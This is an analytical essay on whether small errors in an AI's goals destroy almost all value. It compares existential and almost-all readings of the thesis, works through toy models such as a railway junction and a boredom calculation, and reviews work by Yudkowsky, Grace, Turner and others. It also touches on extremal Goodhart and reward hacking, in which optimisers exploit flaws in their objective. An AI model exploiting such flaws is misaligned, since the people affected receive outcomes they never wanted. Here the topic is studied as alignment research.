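# Do some small errors in an AI's values destroy almost all value, or do almost all of them?

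## Two readings of the claim that value is fragile

The fragility of value is the thesis that a slightly wrong goal loses almost all value. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI use it to argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could ruin the future even if its goals came very close to human values. The thesis could mean that some slightly wrong goals have this result or that nearly all of them do, and evidence for one reading is often no evidence for the other.

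In this literature, a goal is a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists call this rule a utility function, and computer scientists often call it a value function or reward function. Optimising a goal means searching the available options for the one with the highest number and bringing it about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe almost any autonomous agent as a specified goal combined with an algorithm that computes the best behaviour for it. Engineers can improve the algorithm without improving the goal, and if the goal is flawed, a better algorithm can do more harm. King Midas, for example, wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved because the magic was powerful enough to turn his food to gold too.

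Human values also count as a goal in this sense, although nobody has written them down. The usual idealisation is that the numbers represent the values people would endorse after thinking the matter through.

How little has to be wrong? Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. There are four ways to set the switches:

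| Outcome | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's numbers match the human ones for three of the four outcomes, but it still causes the crash because the one wrong number is for the outcome it ranks highest. Nothing in the example makes such an error likely, but it does show why skill at optimising can make matters worse. An agent with few options may never reach the outcome its goal is wrong about, while an agent that searches an enormous range of options picks the one its goal rates highest, even if that rating is high only by mistake. The literature calls this failure extremal Goodhart, in which two measures that agree on ordinary options diverge at the options that maximise one of them.

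Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the claim its name in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*, on the site Read the Sequences. His first example is a mind that has almost every human value but does not dislike repetition, so it fills the future with one excellent experience repeated forever.

### Some departures, or almost all of them

Let U stand for human values and V for a near-miss goal, one that differs from U only slightly. The particular way in which V differs from U is a departure. Write d(U, V) for the distance between the two goals and e for the largest distance that still counts as small. Suppose that the best attainable outcome by the standard of U is x, and that an agent which optimises V brings about y instead. The share of value lost is then

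L(V) = 1 − U(y) / U(x),

where zero on the scale of U marks an outcome of no worth. If y is as good as x, L(V) is 0. If y is worthless, L(V) is 1, as it is at the railway junction. "Almost all value lost" can mean that L(V) exceeds 0.99, so that less than 1% of the best attainable value remains.

On the existential reading, value is fragile if there is at least one V with d(U, V) ≤ e and L(V) > 0.99. "Existential" here means "there exists", as in logic, and doesn't refer to existential risk.

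The almost-all reading adds a probability distribution, m, over the departures within distance e. Value is fragile in this sense if, under m, L(V) > 0.99 with probability close to 1.

One good example is enough to establish the existential reading. Even many examples can't establish the almost-all reading unless they are drawn fairly from m, and writers who invent examples to illustrate a danger do not draw them fairly. The almost-all reading entails the existential one, since an event with a probability near 1 must have at least one instance, but the existential reading does not entail the almost-all one.

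A stronger claim than either is that every small departure loses almost everything. This is false under nearly any measure of distance. Suppose the railway agent had valued the crash at 0.1 instead of 1.0. Its goal would still be wrong, but it would still send both trains straight, and nobody would lose anything. Errors about bad outcomes do no harm as long as those outcomes stay below the top of the ranking. A claim about every departure is defensible if it is limited to certain kinds of departure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their conditions, any fixed goal that omits at least one thing people care about eventually makes people arbitrarily worse off. Their theorem does not cover goals that omit nothing but get the proportions wrong.

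Much of the debate uses vaguer words. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) reconstructs the standard argument for catastrophe before criticising it. In her version, an entity with similar values "will generally create a future of virtually no value". "Generally" might mean more often than not, nearly always, or in the absence of special effort, and refuting one of these readings does not refute the others. The claim can be made more precise. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also begin with what "tends to" happen, in their case when AI systems pursue a fixed consequentialist objective, which is one that scores outcomes and ignores how the agent reached them. But they then treat the objective the designer ends up with as a random variable and state conditions under which virtually any such objective leads to catastrophe.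 This is an almost-all claim stated in terms of probability, though it concerns objectives that carry too little information about what the designer wants, and these may or may not be the ones we would call nearly right.

### What has to be fixed first

Neither reading is true or false until someone specifies four things: how to measure the distance between goals, what the optimiser is and what options it has, how much value counts as "almost all", and whether "small" means a fixed size or any size, however tiny. The almost-all reading also requires a distribution over departures.

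Whether a goal counts as close to human values depends on how distance is measured. One measure is the share of outcomes on which the two goals disagree, which is a quarter for the railway agent. If the junction had ten switches, and so 1,024 settings, and the agent misjudged only one setting, that share would fall to about 0.1%. Another measure is the largest gap between the numbers the two goals assign to any one outcome. By that measure the distance is 1.0, the greatest possible, however many switches there are. Cross and colleagues use the share of outcomes in one of their models. In another, a goal counts as close if it responds to all the same features of the world as human values do, whatever rate it sets for trading one feature against another. Choosing a measure is harder still for a trained AI system, because its internal description of the world may treat as similar two things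 that people consider very different. Grace adds that the tolerable distance need not be the same in every direction, and could be zero in some.

The distribution matters because a list of possible errors doesn't show how likely each one is. Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic near-miss goals exist, but they write that finding the probability of catastrophe would require a prior distribution over the agent's goals, which their model does not contain. They also concede that the catastrophic goal in one of their proofs is not particularly natural, and that they expect the most natural goals to be well aligned when the test of closeness is strict. The distribution that bears on AI risk is presumably that of the departures actual training processes produce, which could differ enormously from a uniform distribution over whatever errors a writer can think of.

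How much value is lost also depends on how powerfully the agent optimises, even if its goal stays the same. Cross and colleagues treat optimisation as a matter of degree, with a number k for the agent's power. In one version, the chance of each outcome is proportional to its initial chance multiplied by the exponential of k times the agent's value for it. In the junction example, with equal initial chances, an agent with k = 0 has no effect, so the trains crash a quarter of the time and the expected human value is 0.5. At k = 10, the chance of a crash is about 70% and the expected value is 0.26, which is bad but well short of losing 99%. The expected value falls below 1% of the best attainable 0.9 only with much more power, such as k = 50.

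How much value is lost depends as much on the agent's options as on its power. If a mechanical lock stops both trains from turning at once, the agent with the catastrophic goal sends them straight and the loss is zero. Similarly, Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, constraining an agent's capabilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes. An agent that valued the crash at exactly 0.9 would be indifferent between the crash and the best outcome, so its choice would depend on how it broke ties. Cross and colleagues would not call that goal catastrophic, because they use the word only for goals that end badly whichever top-ranked outcome the optimiser picks.

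A goal can be harmful without destroying almost all value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a content-recommendation system whose designers care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The best arrangement gives each a score of 5, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement quality raises those two to about 7.1 each and lets the others fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1. The goal leaves out half of what the designers care about, but the loss is 29%, far below the 99% threshold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell still reasonably count this as harmful, because their system starts out with high diversity and well-being and ends up worse than it began.

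Other writers set the threshold for a bad outcome elsewhere. In the argument Grace reconstructs, the bad outcome is about as bad as an empty universe. Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe as performance below a threshold somewhere between the value of deploying an agent that knows nothing (a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there) and the value of letting a highly capable agent optimise an arbitrary goal. They also say that most known cases of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole in its objective, are benign.

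These choices can reverse a verdict. Suppose the best attainable future is ten thousand times as valuable as the present, and an AI system with slightly wrong goals delivers one that is fifty times as valuable as the present. That outcome loses almost all value relative to the best attainable future, but it is a vast improvement on the present, which is closer to the baseline Marklund and colleagues have in mind. Some of the disagreement over whether value is fragile may come only from using different baselines.

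Finally, the word "small" is ambiguous. The claim might be that some goal within one fixed distance, say 5%, is fatal, or that some goal is fatal within every distance above zero, so that no improvement in accuracy short of perfection rules out every fatal goal. The second claim is much stronger, and Cross and colleagues prove a version of it for worlds that vary continuously. It fails at the junction because there are only four outcomes, so any goal that disagrees with human values at all disagrees on at least a quarter of them. If the existential reading is true for one distance, it is also true for any larger distance, which includes all the same goals, but the probability in the almost-all reading can go up or down as the distance grows.

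### Ten components, three of them essential

Suppose that human values have ten components and that three are essential, meaning that an agent optimising a goal missing even one of them produces a worthless future. Leaving out one of the other seven reduces the attainable value by 10%. Suppose also that the only possible error is the complete removal of one component, and that each component is equally likely to be removed.

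The existential reading is true because three of the departures destroy almost all value. The almost-all reading is false because the share that do so is 30%. That share is still too high to reassure anyone deciding whether to switch the agent on. The average loss is 37%, and these figures give some basis for saying that small errors "tend to" be disastrous, but that claim is different from the almost-all reading.

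If the error removes two components at random, the chance of losing at least one essential component rises to 53%. It is 92% with five removed and 100% with eight. But a goal that lacks half of what people care about is too badly wrong by most standards to count as a near miss, so its failure is little evidence about goals that are nearly right.

If all ten components were essential, every deletion would be fatal. LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, a wiki entry from an online forum where people have long argued about the thesis, does not separate this case from the weaker one in which only some deletions are fatal. The entry defines fragility as the thesis that losing even a small part of the rules that make up human values "could" lead to unacceptable results, which requires only that some small losses do so. It then compares values to a telephone number, where getting nine digits out of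 ten right does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the intended friend. But every digit of a telephone number is essential, so a reader who accepts the definition because of this comparison has also accepted the much stronger claim that every small loss is fatal.

If the same three components are essential but training only reweights components and never deletes them, the agent will care a little too much about one thing and a little too little about another. The share of errors that are fatal may then be zero, even though the same three deletions would still be fatal. It may also be above zero, because a strong optimiser with the right options can sacrifice one component entirely for another that it overweights, and Cross and colleagues give conditions under which that happens. But the fact that the three deletions would be fatal is no evidence that it will happen.

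Grace's objection to the original examples is of this kind. She thinks they show that "value is not resilient to having components of it moved to zero", which does not imply much about smaller perturbations, and she expects smaller perturbations from AI systems that learn from large amounts of data. This is a conjecture about the distribution of errors, and it could be wrong. If the dislike of repetition were one of the three essential components and training reliably missed it, close to 100% of the errors that occurred would be fatal, even though only three of the ten possible deletions would be.

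## The original texts and their thought experiments

The thesis that value is fragile comes from a handful of essays and reference entries that Yudkowsky and his colleagues wrote between 2009 and 2016, and the wording changes from one to the next. In the original essay, on Read the Sequences, he makes four claims that differ in strength and in subject:

| What Yudkowsky claims | What the claim ranges over | How many of them |
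|---|---|---|
| The future contains almost nothing of worth | Futures not shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals | All |
| Losing just this one thing makes the future worthless | Dimensions of human value | More than one, but not all |
| The future ends up dull and pointless | Futures in which the chain of inheritance from human morals has broken | "With very high probability" |
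| The agent explores for a while, then repeats the best option it has found | Possible expected utility maximisers | "The vast majority" |

An expected utility maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the best average result by its own goal, weighting each possible result by its probability.

Only the claim about dimensions deals directly with near-miss goals. Yudkowsky writes, "Not every single blow will shatter all value," and adds that more than one possible blow will, where a blow is the loss of one dimension. This is almost the existential reading, except that it requires at least two fatal departures instead of one. It also implies that some departures are not fatal.

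Neither of the two claims about frequency is about small departures, though both sound like the almost-all reading. "The vast majority" refers to every goal an agent could have, including filling the universe with paperclips. Goals close to human values are presumably a tiny fraction of these, so the claim could hold for 99.999% of possible agents even if all the goals close to human values were harmless. "With very high probability" applies once the inheritance from human morals has broken down, and Yudkowsky doesn't say how likely the different kinds of breakdown are. He describes the result as "moral noise" and a universe tiled with paperclips, which suggests goals with no connection to human values.

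Near the end of the essay, he addresses something closer to small errors. He warns that a wonderful future will not appear if our values are gone or "even disturbed in the wrong dimension", and that they will shatter if something touches them "too hard" there. This covers a wider class of departures than before, since a disturbance need not be a deletion. But he still claims only that some departures would prevent a wonderful future, because the warning is limited to the wrong dimensions and "too hard" allows that a lighter touch might do no damage.

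### Whether a near miss counts as inheritance

The universal claim in the table covers near-miss goals only if they fall short of "detailed reliable inheritance", and Yudkowsky does not define that phrase. Suppose human value has ten components and an AI system's goal reproduces nine of them. If nine out of ten is detailed enough, the claim does not apply to the system. If it isn't, the claim implies that the future will be almost worthless whichever component is missing, which contradicts his statement that not every loss is fatal.

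The essay is consistent if "detailed" inheritance means inheritance that preserves the dimensions whose loss would destroy almost all value. But this reading makes the universal claim nearly true by definition, and it leaves open how many near-miss goals would fail to preserve those dimensions. The claim would be equally true if one component in ten were essential or if nine in ten were.

The claim also gives only a necessary condition for a good future. A goal could inherit a great deal from human morals and still lead to a terrible future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point in his essay *An even deeper atheism*, where he asks whether some humans' values would also lead to a bad future, and suggests Stalin's as an example.

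Yudkowsky wants the AI to inherit "metamorals" as well as morals, which presumably means the standards people use to revise their moral views. In the abstract of *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), he recommends that an AI learn human values in detail and then use them as a basis for further reflection. An AI that reflected on its values using those standards might correct some of the errors it started with.

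Yudkowsky made the same point more explicitly in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), his summary of the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded. MIRI's answer to fragility is indirect normativity. Programmers would have the AI study people and work out what those people would want if they knew more and understood themselves better, instead of giving it a list of good things to pursue. MIRI hopes that if two projects both did this correctly, the results would have about equal expected value even if one project's researchers were 20% kinder.

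MIRI treats a slightly wrong list of final goals as dangerous, but hopes that slight differences in the intentions behind a sound method will not matter much. Whether an AI's values count as a dangerous near miss depends on when someone compares them with human values. An AI whose first guess at human values is 5% wrong may be harmless if it keeps correcting itself, but ruinous if it locks in that guess.

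### How the claim changed in later texts

In another essay, on boredom, Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. He calls making such a list a fool's errand, because nobody knows how human values would change if a single emotion disappeared. Still, he thinks that losing any one of the three would lose most of the expected value of the future. "Most" could mean 60%, well short of the 99% needed to count as almost all.

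He adds that, conversely, we might want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved just these few qualities. Such a species would have inherited nothing from humans and could differ from us in most of its other values. If its future would still be worth something to us, some very large departures from human values leave a good deal of value intact. That is hard to reconcile with the universal claim in *Value is Fragile*, and it suggests that Yudkowsky thinks the danger is concentrated in a few dimensions.

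In the longer version of his 2011 paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, he returns to goals in general and argues that most random utility functions lead to sterile, boring futures. An older version of the LessWrong entry on complexity of value pairs a similar claim with a much weaker one. Its editors write that a random artificial general intelligence is "highly unlikely" to maximise human values, while a poorly constructed one "might" turn us into blobs of perpetual orgasm. A reader who conflates the two claims will think a poorly constructed AI is highly likely to do this.

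MIRI's version begins by saying that getting a goal system 90% right does not give you 90% of the value. This sounds like a claim about all errors, but it only denies that value rises in proportion to accuracy. It would be true if a 90% correct goal delivered 60% of the value, or 99%. MIRI then says there are "multiple dimensions" whose elimination would eliminate almost all value, which is again a claim that some errors are fatal. It also compares building a safe AI to reaching a threshold that is good enough, as opposed to making one 10% improvement after another. If such a threshold exists, a goal below it can fail completely, but a goal above it is safe even if imperfect. This fits poorly with the idea that nearly all small errors are fatal, unless the threshold is extremely close to perfection, and MIRI does not say where it is.

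Yudkowsky comes closest to the almost-all reading in a remark about a definition of happiness. It appears in a later version of the LessWrong entry, which he edited with others and which they last updated in April 2016. They imagine an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and write that if someone begins to mutate it, the value that the corresponding AI creates "falls off rapidly". Carlsmith quotes this remark as evidence that Yudkowsky, at least at times, seems to extend the point to many directions of subtle change.

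The word "mutate" suggests random changes, as in biology, and a rapid fall suggests that most of them do serious damage. This is an almost-all claim, and its implied distribution over departures comes from altering bytes chosen at random. But that distribution depends on how the specification is written. Each byte can take 255 other values, so there are 255,000 ways to alter a single byte out of 1,000, and a different programming language would turn a different set of 255,000 goals into one-byte errors. A one-byte error could also change the AI's goal enormously or not at all, because it can garble everything after it in a tightly compressed file but may change nothing in a file that states everything several times.

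The example that follows the remark does not match the implied distribution. The LessWrong editors write that an AI with only 950 of the 1,000 bytes "may" create 0% of the value, not 95%. It has understood everything about a life well lived except that a conscious observer has to experience it. The editors chose to delete exactly the 50 bytes that state this requirement, and random damage would almost never remove one requirement so cleanly. If the requirement takes up 50 bytes and 50 of the 1,000 vanish at random, it will lose two or three bytes on average, and the chance that it loses at least one is about 93%. The almost-all reading then depends on whether an AI can still make sense of a requirement with two or three bytes missing, which is a question for mathematical models of random mutation.

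### Three deletions

Each of the three thought experiments in the original essay also removes one thing from an otherwise complete set of human values. The best known is the mind without boredom, described above, which replays one experience forever.

In another case, the mind knows which feelings people enjoy most, but not that those feelings are supposed to be about something real. It feels as though it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these. Yudkowsky calls this mind its own experience machine, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives its users any experience they like while their bodies float in a tank. Yudkowsky says the future would be good if the mind pursued the feelings together with the things they are about.

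The remaining case is the reverse. The mind values everything people value except subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky is less confident about this case. He admits he does not quite know that such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him to some extent.

Each example depends on three assumptions: that a mind could have the goal in question, that optimising the goal would produce the future he describes, and that this future would be worth almost nothing. If all three hold, removing that one dimension of value destroys almost all value. Three such cases are enough to support his claim that more than one dimension is essential, but they can't show what share are, because nobody has a full list of the dimensions.

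A partial list of human values suggests that the share of small errors that destroy almost all value may not be high. The LessWrong editors quote the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people seem to value for their own sake, including life, consciousness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, power, "adventure and novelty" and good reputation. Removing consciousness could plausibly ruin everything else on the list. It is much less plausible that losing only good reputation would leave a future worth under 1% of the best attainable one.

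Yudkowsky also gives too little support for the assumption that the goal would produce the future. Without boredom, replaying one experience is the best plan only if the mind's other values add up moment by moment, so that a million copies of the best moment are worth a million times as much as one. Some values on Frankena's list may not work this way. A mind that wanted knowledge would gain nothing from making the same discovery twice, and a mind that cared about friendship might want its friendships to develop. Either mind would have a reason to move on even if it didn't dislike repetition. The mind in the example must therefore lack both boredom and any other value that favours variety, so the deletion is larger than it first appears.

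### Novelty as a means to other ends

Several of Yudkowsky's readers objected that an AI would not need boredom among its final goals, because seeking novelty is useful to almost any agent. An agent that gets stuck repeating one thing will miss better ways of getting what it wants, so anything that does science or builds spaceships has reason to explore. One reader made the same argument about the experience machine, because accurate beliefs also help with almost any goal. If the objection is right, removing boredom from an agent's goals does little harm, because the agent will seek novelty anyway.

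Yudkowsky's reply concerns how much exploration is efficient. An agent can search for better options or use the best one it has found. Early on it should search hard, because it can use a discovery many times. Later, discoveries become rarer and less time remains to use them, so it should search less and use the best known option more. A paperclip maximiser would work hard to invent better ways to make paperclips, then repeat the best one for the rest of time. Humans, by contrast, dislike repetition and want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, even when they have nothing further to gain from it.

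An exchange under the forum announcement of *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* illustrates the disagreement. One commenter insisted that efficient optimisers do exhibit boredom when they explore a mostly unexplored space. Another asked whether this was like saying that they experience hunger if they need to eat to live. Just as an agent that eats only to stay alive would stop once it found another source of energy, an agent that explores only to find better options will stop once searching is no longer worthwhile.

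The reply works if the returns to searching run out. They might not if the agent has rivals that keep changing the problem. Another reader argued that continued competition would make constant learning, and with it boredom, permanently necessary. This would protect novelty only while the competition lasted, and even then there might be no one who experiences the novelty. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game forever, while machines without feelings do the drudgery of searching for a better one.

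In *Value is Fragile* he also argues that a superintelligence would not recognize its goal as a mistake and rewrite it, because it would use its current goal to judge whether a rewrite was an improvement. If a mind has no dislike of repetition, a version of it that spent resources on variety would achieve less by its current goal.

Even if the objectors are right that exploration and accurate beliefs are useful to every agent, it does not follow that an agent needs conscious experience to have them. Some of the objectors suspect that it does. If they are wrong, leaving consciousness out of an AI's values would still destroy almost all value, and the existential reading would hold.

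### Futures that some people would choose

A different objection is that these futures may not be worthless. Carlsmith reports that a decent number of people, including some of his friends, endorse futures of endlessly repeated bliss or of experience machines. He also knows a few people who are much less excited than Yudkowsky about a deep tie between consciousness and moral importance, though he calls their view fringe. Judged by these people's values, the deletions in the essay may destroy very little value.

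A defender of the thought experiments can answer that such people would change their minds after enough reflection. Carlsmith replies that such strong convergence is a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. The examples therefore show that certain deletions are fatal when judged by values like Yudkowsky's. The fact that some people hold the supposedly fatal values is a separate kind of evidence about how much human values can differ without disaster.

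### Departures smaller than a deletion

Grace's objection applies even if every deletion in the essay would destroy almost all value. She argues that value could still survive errors smaller than the removal of a whole component. She also suggests how people came to confuse the two kinds of error. Leaving out boredom, she writes, is the kind of mistake a person makes when writing down human values from memory, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. She guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people remembered the conclusion without revisiting it after deep learning, which infers patterns from large amounts of data, became the main approach.

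The later texts partly support this diagnosis. The LessWrong editors infer from fragility and two related propositions that there may be no simple hand-coded goal that achieves 90%, or even 20%, of the potential value. This conclusion is about goals that programmers write themselves, so it might not apply to a system that learned its values from data.

Grace then asks for an example of a goal that is close enough to human values for an AI to have acquired it through extensive training, yet is an absolute disaster. She considers a few candidates. The AI might have a slightly different concept of justice, or value satisfaction "a smidgen more relative to joy" than it should. It might also notice how rarely people act, conclude that they want the world to stay much as it is, and crush any effort to improve things.

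The last candidate, an AI that froze the world in its present state, could qualify. It would lose over 99% of the attainable value if the best attainable future is more than a hundred times as valuable as the present. People living in that world might not notice a catastrophe. But this AI has badly misjudged how much people want improvement, so its goal may be too far from human values to count as a near miss.

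Two months after Grace's essay, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein published a point-by-point rebuttal, *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022). They argue that existing work already addresses her objections or that the objections disappear under a slightly different version of the argument. On values, they argue that the potential for discrepancies between AI systems and people is greater than commonly acknowledged. This claim concerns how wrong an AI's goal will be, and it could be true even if small errors were harmless. If they are right, the case for catastrophe depends less on fragility, because large errors can destroy almost all value even if value is not fragile.

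The note *Formalizing the fragility of values* answers her request literally. If a minus sign is put in front of an accurate specification of human values, the AI will work towards the worst possible outcome. The change amounts to about one bit, the smallest unit of information. The note adds that small changes usually have small effects, so it presents the minus sign as a possible case, not a typical one. The change is small only when measured by the length of the edit. The resulting ranking of outcomes is as wrong as a ranking can be, because it reverses people's preference between any two outcomes that they do not rank equally.

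MIRI's retelling of the boredom example gives a better answer to Grace's question, although it predates the question. Its aliens share almost all human values, but their "parameter setting" for boredom is much lower, so they might use most of their computing power to repeat a single peak experience with slightly different pixel colours each time. Their dislike of repetition is weakened rather than removed, although a "much lower" setting is hardly a small change.

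A toy calculation shows when the weaker parameter would matter. Suppose the future has room for a million experiences, and there are a million different ones to choose from. One is worth 10.1 and the rest are worth 10 each, but people value each repeat of an experience half as much as the time before. The best future contains every experience once and is worth about 10 million. A mind that doesn't dislike repetition fills every slot with the 10.1 experience. By human standards, that future is worth 10.1 + 5.05 + 2.525 and so on, which never exceeds 20.2, so the mind has lost more than 99.999% of the attainable value.

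Suppose instead that the mind has a very weak dislike of repetition, so that each repeat loses 2% of its value rather than half. A second showing of the best experience is then worth about 9.9, while something new is worth 10. The mind never repeats anything, so no value is lost even though the parameter is 25 times too weak. This is because the new experiences are almost as good as the best one. If they were much worse, the mind would repeat its favourites and the loss would be larger. In this example, deleting the dislike of repetition destroys almost all value but severely reweighting it destroys none, which is the gap that Grace points to.

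Counting a change in pixel colours as novelty is more dangerous than the low setting. Suppose the mind dislikes repetition exactly as much as people do, but counts a recoloured copy as a new experience. It can fill the million slots with recoloured versions of the 10.1 experience without repeating anything by its own standard. People would count these as one experience repeated a million times, and the total would again be at most 20.2.

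In this case every component is still present with its correct weight. The mind agrees with people about whether two novels or two holidays are the same, because ordinary experiences seldom differ only in colour. It disagrees only about recoloured copies, which hardly anyone makes until an optimiser has a reason to make millions of them. This is extremal Goodhart, and it fits most of Grace's description, because the goal is very close to a human one in ordinary use but disastrous at the extreme. The case does not show that training would produce such a goal. People do not consider a recoloured print of a film a new film, and an AI system could learn this from the data.

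Yudkowsky does not claim that every difference in boredom would destroy almost all value, though he does not estimate how large a difference would be tolerable. In his essay on boredom, he also imagines aliens who tire of things more easily than we do. Their civilisation would seem needlessly chaotic to us and lower in quality, since they would never play one game long enough to get good at it, but he does not call it worthless. If their boredom and ours were "similar enough", he writes, each civilisation might find the other worth visiting.

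Another reply to Grace is that AI systems will learn from data but could still miss a whole component. The LessWrong editors warn that labelled examples may not include the distinctions needed to pin down every part of the 1,000-byte specification, and that it would be very bad if 50 bytes remained ambiguous. Two of Yudkowsky's thought experiments fit this worry. In most records of a discovery, someone feels triumphant and has also found something real. In every record of a life well lived, a conscious person lived it. If two things always occur together in the data, the data cannot show which of them people care about, so a system could learn from an enormous number of such examples and still end up with a goal that omits one of the two.

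This is the best argument that the essay's deletions remain relevant to trained systems, and it gives a reason why training might produce these errors in particular, which the thought experiments do not. One weakness is that people also argue about how they live, and a large body of human writing contains many discussions of experience machines, including Nozick's and Yudkowsky's. A system trained on that writing would have evidence about which of the two things people care about. It might still not act on that evidence, because a system can have accurate information about what people value without sharing those values.

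## Mathematical results on the worst small error

Whether any small error is fatal depends on which errors count as small. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made this point in a discussion of Grace's earlier essay questioning the fragility thesis. He thought that value is fragile under many mathematically simple measures of how far apart two sets of values are, but might not be very fragile under a measure that follows human concepts. Nobody knows how to write down a measure that does.

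Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued that people could agree on a distance and still misunderstand each other. He describes fragility as how much the worth of the final outcome changes under a given set of perturbations and a given dynamics. If the perturbations are changes to an AI's goal, the dynamics is everything else that determines the outcome, such as how the AI searches and how society responds to it. Someone who expects one powerful maximiser to take over quickly may call value fragile, while someone who expects many AI systems with partly aligned incentives to develop slowly may deny it. Turner also mentions quantilisers, which pick at random from, say, the top 1% of options instead of taking the best. A quantiliser and a maximiser with the same flawed goal can produce very different futures.

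Wentworth preferred to leave the dynamics out. He thought the concept of fragility was useful because researchers could study it once and reuse the answer in many scenarios. Under his proposal, they would only have to specify a distance for each scenario. If one AI takes over quickly, the distance probably comes from that AI's own concepts. If competing firms run by AI systems shape the future, outcomes with similar profits may count as similar.

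The two then largely converged on replacing U with V and asking whether the best reachable outcome by V is also nearly the best by U. In this formulation, the dynamics matters only by determining which outcomes are reachable. Turner said this was basically what he had in mind, though he hadn't decided whether good theorems could be found. The formulation handles changes in an agent's options well, but it handles Turner's own example less well because a quantiliser does not pick the best outcome by any goal.

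Wentworth also sketched what such a theorem might look like. Near its highest point, a smooth function is shaped like the top of a hill. If w* is the best world by the standard of U, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the distances by which another world w differs from it in various directions, then

U(w) ≈ U(w*) − ½(λ₁t₁² + λ₂t₂² + …).

Each λ measures how steeply value falls in one direction. These numbers come from the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of U. Suppose U(w*) is 1, and λ is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A move of 0.1 in the steep direction destroys half the value, while the same move in the flat direction destroys 0.005%. If the reachable worlds near w* differ from it only in flat directions, all of them are nearly as good as w*. If they also differ in steep directions, value is fragile to any error that moves the agent's optimum in a steep direction.

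Wentworth said that this model has "a very long list of problems", but he didn't list them. One is presumably that the approximation holds only near w*, whereas extremal Goodhart concerns outcomes far from it. Another is that the result depends on the kind of error. If the error adds a constant slope of 0.1 to the agent's goal in each direction, instead of moving its optimum by a fixed distance, the optimum moves by 0.1/λ, which is 0.001 in the steep direction and 10 in the flat one. The shift in the steep direction then destroys 0.005% of all value, and the shift in the flat direction destroys half. The dangerous direction has changed although U has not, which supports Turner's view that fragility is relative to a set of perturbations.

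### Goals that nearly agree on every outcome

No small error is catastrophic if distance means the largest gap between the numbers that two goals give to any one outcome. Suppose that this gap is at most e for U and V. As before, x is the best attainable outcome by U, and y is what an agent optimising V brings about. Then:

1. U(y) ≥ V(y) − e, because the two goals differ by at most e at y.
2. V(y) ≥ V(x), because y is the best outcome by V.
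3. V(x) ≥ U(x) − e, because the two goals differ by at most e at x.

Together these give U(y) ≥ U(x) − 2e, so optimising the wrong goal lowers U by at most 2e. Turner cites the same bound, 2e per time step, for an agent that earns reward over time.

If the best outcome is worth 0.9 and e is 0.05, the agent loses at most 0.1, or 11% of the best outcome's value. The proof doesn't depend on how many options the agent has, so the bound holds for a superintelligence as well as for a railway controller. It also holds when outcomes are uncertain, because if two goals differ by at most e on every outcome, their averages also differ by at most e.

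A goal that loses 99% of the attainable value must therefore misjudge x or y by at least 49.5% of that value. For example, the mind that counts recoloured copies as new experiences gives about 10 million to a future that people would rate at about 20, so its goal is far from human values by this distance. The existential reading is therefore false for any e below 49.5% of the best attainable value, and anyone who thinks that small errors can destroy almost all value must be measuring distance differently.

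The bound is less reassuring in practice, because nobody can check a goal on every outcome, and a superintelligence could bring about outcomes that no one has ever imagined. The size of e also matters only relative to how much outcomes differ in value. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that if you multiply a goal by a tiny number, the result is very close to its own negative, although the two rank outcomes in opposite orders. The bound still holds in that case, but it allows even the worst outcome, because 2e is larger than the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes.

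### Goals that agree on nearly every outcome

Developers can test a goal only on a sample of outcomes, so a more realistic measure of the distance between two goals is how often they disagree. By this measure, a tiny error can destroy almost all value.

Cross and colleagues first consider a world with finitely many outcomes, which both people and the agent score from 0 to 1. If people give no outcome a perfect 1, a single wrong score is enough for catastrophe, as at the railway junction. If they give some outcomes a 1 and use at least three different scores overall, a catastrophic goal must have the wrong score for every perfect outcome and at least one other. With ten switches and 1,024 settings, of which people consider 100 perfect, that means at least 101 wrong scores, or almost 10%. This protection depends on capping the agent's scores at 1. A crash that the agent scores at 1 only ties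 with the 100 perfect settings, so an agent that breaks ties at random would choose it about 1% of the time. If the agent could score the crash at 1.1, one wrong score would again be enough for catastrophe.

In a continuous world, no degree of agreement short of perfection rules out catastrophe. Here the test is whether U and V differ by more than some tolerance on less than some share of sampled outcomes. For any tolerance and any share above zero, Cross and colleagues construct a catastrophic V that passes:

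1. Start with U and trim its highest and lowest values slightly, by less than the tolerance, so that no outcome scores 1.
2. Find the worst outcome by U and add a thin spike there that rises to 1.
3. Add a thin dip to 0 somewhere else, so that V uses the full range of scores.
4. Make the spike and the dip thinner until a sampled outcome almost never falls inside either.

V now has its single highest point at the worst outcome in the world, and a strong enough optimiser will go there.

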